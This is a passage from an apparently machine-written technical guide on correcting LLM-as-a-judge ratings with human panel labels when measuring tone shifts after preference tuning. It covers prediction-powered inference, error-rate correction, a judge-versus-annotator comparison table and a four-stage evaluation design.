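The uncorrected judge gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval lies entirely above the panel's. The corrected judge's interval is slightly narrower than the panel's.

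The last row uses a refinement from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. The simple correction gives the judge full weight, which can make the estimate worse than the panel's alone if the judge is poor. The refined version gives the judge a weight λ that depends on how well its ratings predict the human ones:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

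Here $\bar{y}$ is the panel's average, and the part in brackets is the difference between the judge's averages on the large and small sets. The estimate is just the panel's average when λ is 0 and the simple correction when λ is 1. The best λ in the example is 0.64.

None of these methods removes the panel's own errors. If the assessors score the tuned model too high on warmth because it ends its replies with questions, the corrected judge's scores will contain the same error.

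The correction also doesn't reduce the error caused by differences between assessors. The table left these differences out. Including them, with the earlier assessor standard deviation of 0.5, raises the margin of error from 0.29 to 0.45 points for the panel alone and from 0.22 to 0.41 for the weighted estimate. Adding the judge then narrows the interval by a tenth instead of a quarter. When assessors disagree about the size of a shift, the team will gain more from training them better or recruiting a few more than from adding a judge.

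### How much a judge can add

Even with unlimited judge ratings, the gain has a ceiling. Dorner and colleagues express it as the factor by which the judge multiplies the value of the human labels:

$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' verdicts on the same cases. For yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better. A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 human labels worth at most 267, a correlation of 0.7 makes them worth 392, and it takes a correlation of 0.9 to make them worth about 1,050.

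Their best-known result is that the factor can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate at its task than the evaluated model is. That condition makes sense for questions with correct answers, but it is hard to apply to warmth, because there is no accuracy score for warmth on which to compare the judge and the model. For a behavioural shift, the team should measure the correlation on its own 200 shared pairs and calculate the factor's upper limit from it.

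Measured gains have been modest. With GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the standard, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible factor stayed below two for all six chat models they examined, though it came close for some. Those models date from 2023, and newer judges may correlate better with people. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) proposes a similar combination for estimating how often people prefer one model to another, and defines a ratio that predicts from the data how many human labels a given judge will save. A team could calculate this ratio after a pilot round to decide whether to include the judge.

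### Correcting with error rates

An older method, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, corrects the judge through its error rates. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the tuned answer, $q_1$ the judge's accuracy when the tuned answer really is warmer, and $q_0$ its accuracy when the baseline answer is. The corrected share is

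$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the biased judge above, this gives (0.53 + 0.77 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.5, the true value. The denominator is Youden's J, which is small for a poor judge, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out confidence intervals for this method and compared it with using the same human labels directly. Under their condition for when a judge is worth using, it must be right more than about 85% of the time if the true split is even and it is equally accurate on both sides. They tested seven judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge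 is worth using also depends on the task.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with the same labels, prediction-powered methods have lower variance in large samples than the method based on error rates. Suppose the true split is 50–50 and the judge is right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct. By their formulas, the simple prediction-powered correction then has 80% of the variance of human labels alone, and the weighted version has 64%. The method based on error rates has 178%, so a team using it would do better to discard the judge and rely on the human labels.

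The older method has one advantage. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the labelled sample contains a different mix of cases from the rest, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Even so, Fiedler's results are a strong argument against measuring the error rates once and reusing them for every later tuning run. In biology, correcting the judge's estimates of −12.7 and −11.5 points with error rates shared between the two models moved them to −33.0 and −21.8, further from the true value of +4.8.

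With separate human labels for each model, the weighted prediction-powered estimates for biology were +14.9 and +13.7 points. They had the right sign but were about three times too large, and one of the two intervals still excluded the true value. In mathematics, both estimates from the same method were within about a point of the true value. Fiedler concludes that researchers with a very poor judge should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula.

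A judge's error rates can also vary within one model's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate and allows those rates to differ between groups of answers. The invented team could use this, because its judge may recognise warmth well in personal advice but badly in refusals.

Whichever method the team chooses, its report should let others check the correction. Fiedler recommends stating whether the figures are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, which models those labels came from, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. The report should also give the judge's accuracy for each model and the difference between those accuracies.

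### Two judges and three annotators

No published study appears to have compared a trained panel with an automated judge before and after preference tuning. The nearest evidence comes from *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2026), a study of which layers of a model to adjust during tuning. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by direct preference optimization, once with small sets of trainable weights in every layer and once with them only in a block of layers near the middle. The study therefore compares two tuned versions of each model.

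For each prompt, two judges chose the better of the two versions' answers or declared a tie. Each judge saw the answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Three people made the same comparison on 120 prompts per model without knowing which version was which. The table shows the all-layer version's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Evaluator | Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
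|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 1,000 | 6.1 (1.3 to 11.0) | 4.3 (−0.2 to 8.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000 | 7.7 (2.3 to 13.0) | 2.9 (−2.1 to 7.9) |
| Three people | 120 | 6.9 (−6.1 to 19.7) | 8.9 (−2.8 to 20.3) |

On Llama, the human estimate lies between the two judges' estimates. Only the human interval includes zero, but it is wider mainly because it rests on fewer prompts. If the human result had stayed the same over 1,000 prompts, its interval would have run from about 2 to 11 points. The three annotators would have needed about 860 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.9 points.

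The judges and the people had similar averages but often disagreed on individual prompts, so they may not have been measuring the same thing. On Llama prompts, the human majority's verdict matched DeepSeek's 58% of the time and GPT-5.5's 66% of the time. On Qwen prompts, the figures were 40% and 49%. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would match 33% of the time. Some of the mismatch comes from the people's own inconsistency. When they saw a prompt twice, they repeated their verdict on only 83% of the Qwen prompts and 89% of the Llama prompts.

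The study also provides little evidence about trained panels. Its annotators were the three researchers, who read Chinese translations of English answers and chose the better answer instead of rating an attribute. The study illustrates the difference in power well, but it can't show whether a judge or a panel is more accurate about tone.

### A staged design

The invented team can use each instrument for what it does best. It keeps its 20 refusal prompts for the discrimination test and samples 2,200 real user requests for everything else. Before it generates any answers, it writes down its main attributes and the shift it would consider important. It then works through four stages:

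1. *Control.* The team runs the identical-model control on both instruments. Assessors sort 24 tetrads made from two batches of baseline answers, mixed in with the real ones from the next stage, and the judge compares the same two batches. This control can't expose the judge's bias towards long answers, because answers from the same model have the same distribution of lengths.
2. *Tetrad.* Each assessor sorts eight sets of four short refusals, for a total of 64. With a d′ of 1, this gives a power of about 78%, compared with 40% for 24 sets. This stage can reveal a change that nobody put on the list.
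3. *Profile.* The team draws 200 of the 2,200 requests at random, and each assessor rates both models' answers to 25 of them. For warmth and the other attributes that apply to every answer, this gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the judge. Refusal manner needs its own sample of requests that both models decline.
4. *Corrected judge.* The judge rates all 2,200 pairs on the same scales, with the panel's definitions and reference samples. The team uses the 200 shared pairs to correct its ratings, separately for each attribute.

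The judge is also used to find rare behaviours. If it flags harmful advice in 68 (3.4%) of the 2,000 pairs that the panel hasn't read, the assessors read those 68 pairs mixed with 68 unflagged ones, without being told which are which. Kempf and colleagues likewise consider manual checks essential for the most important differences that an automated system reports. If the assessors confirm most of the flagged cases and nearly all of them come from the tuned model, the team has found a change that its averages would have missed.

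The unflagged pairs give only a rough check on whether the judge is overlooking cases. Finding no harmful advice in 68 of them would still be compatible with a rate of up to 4.3% among all unflagged pairs, which could be more cases than the judge found. The team can report that the behaviour exists and give a minimum for how often it occurs, but would need to read many more unflagged pairs to set a useful maximum.

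If the judge's scores alone show a significant increase in warmth but the corrected interval includes zero, the team should report that it has not established a shift, and give the interval so that others can see how large a shift remains possible. If the raw and corrected estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the team should report the judge's bias as a separate finding and look for its cause with decoys, such as lengthened baseline answers.

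The four stages would take the panel about 25 hours, or a little over three hours per assessor, assuming two minutes per tetrad and the earlier reading speed for everything else. This excludes training and the separate sample for refusal manner. Having all eight assessors rate the same 60 prompts would take 37 hours.
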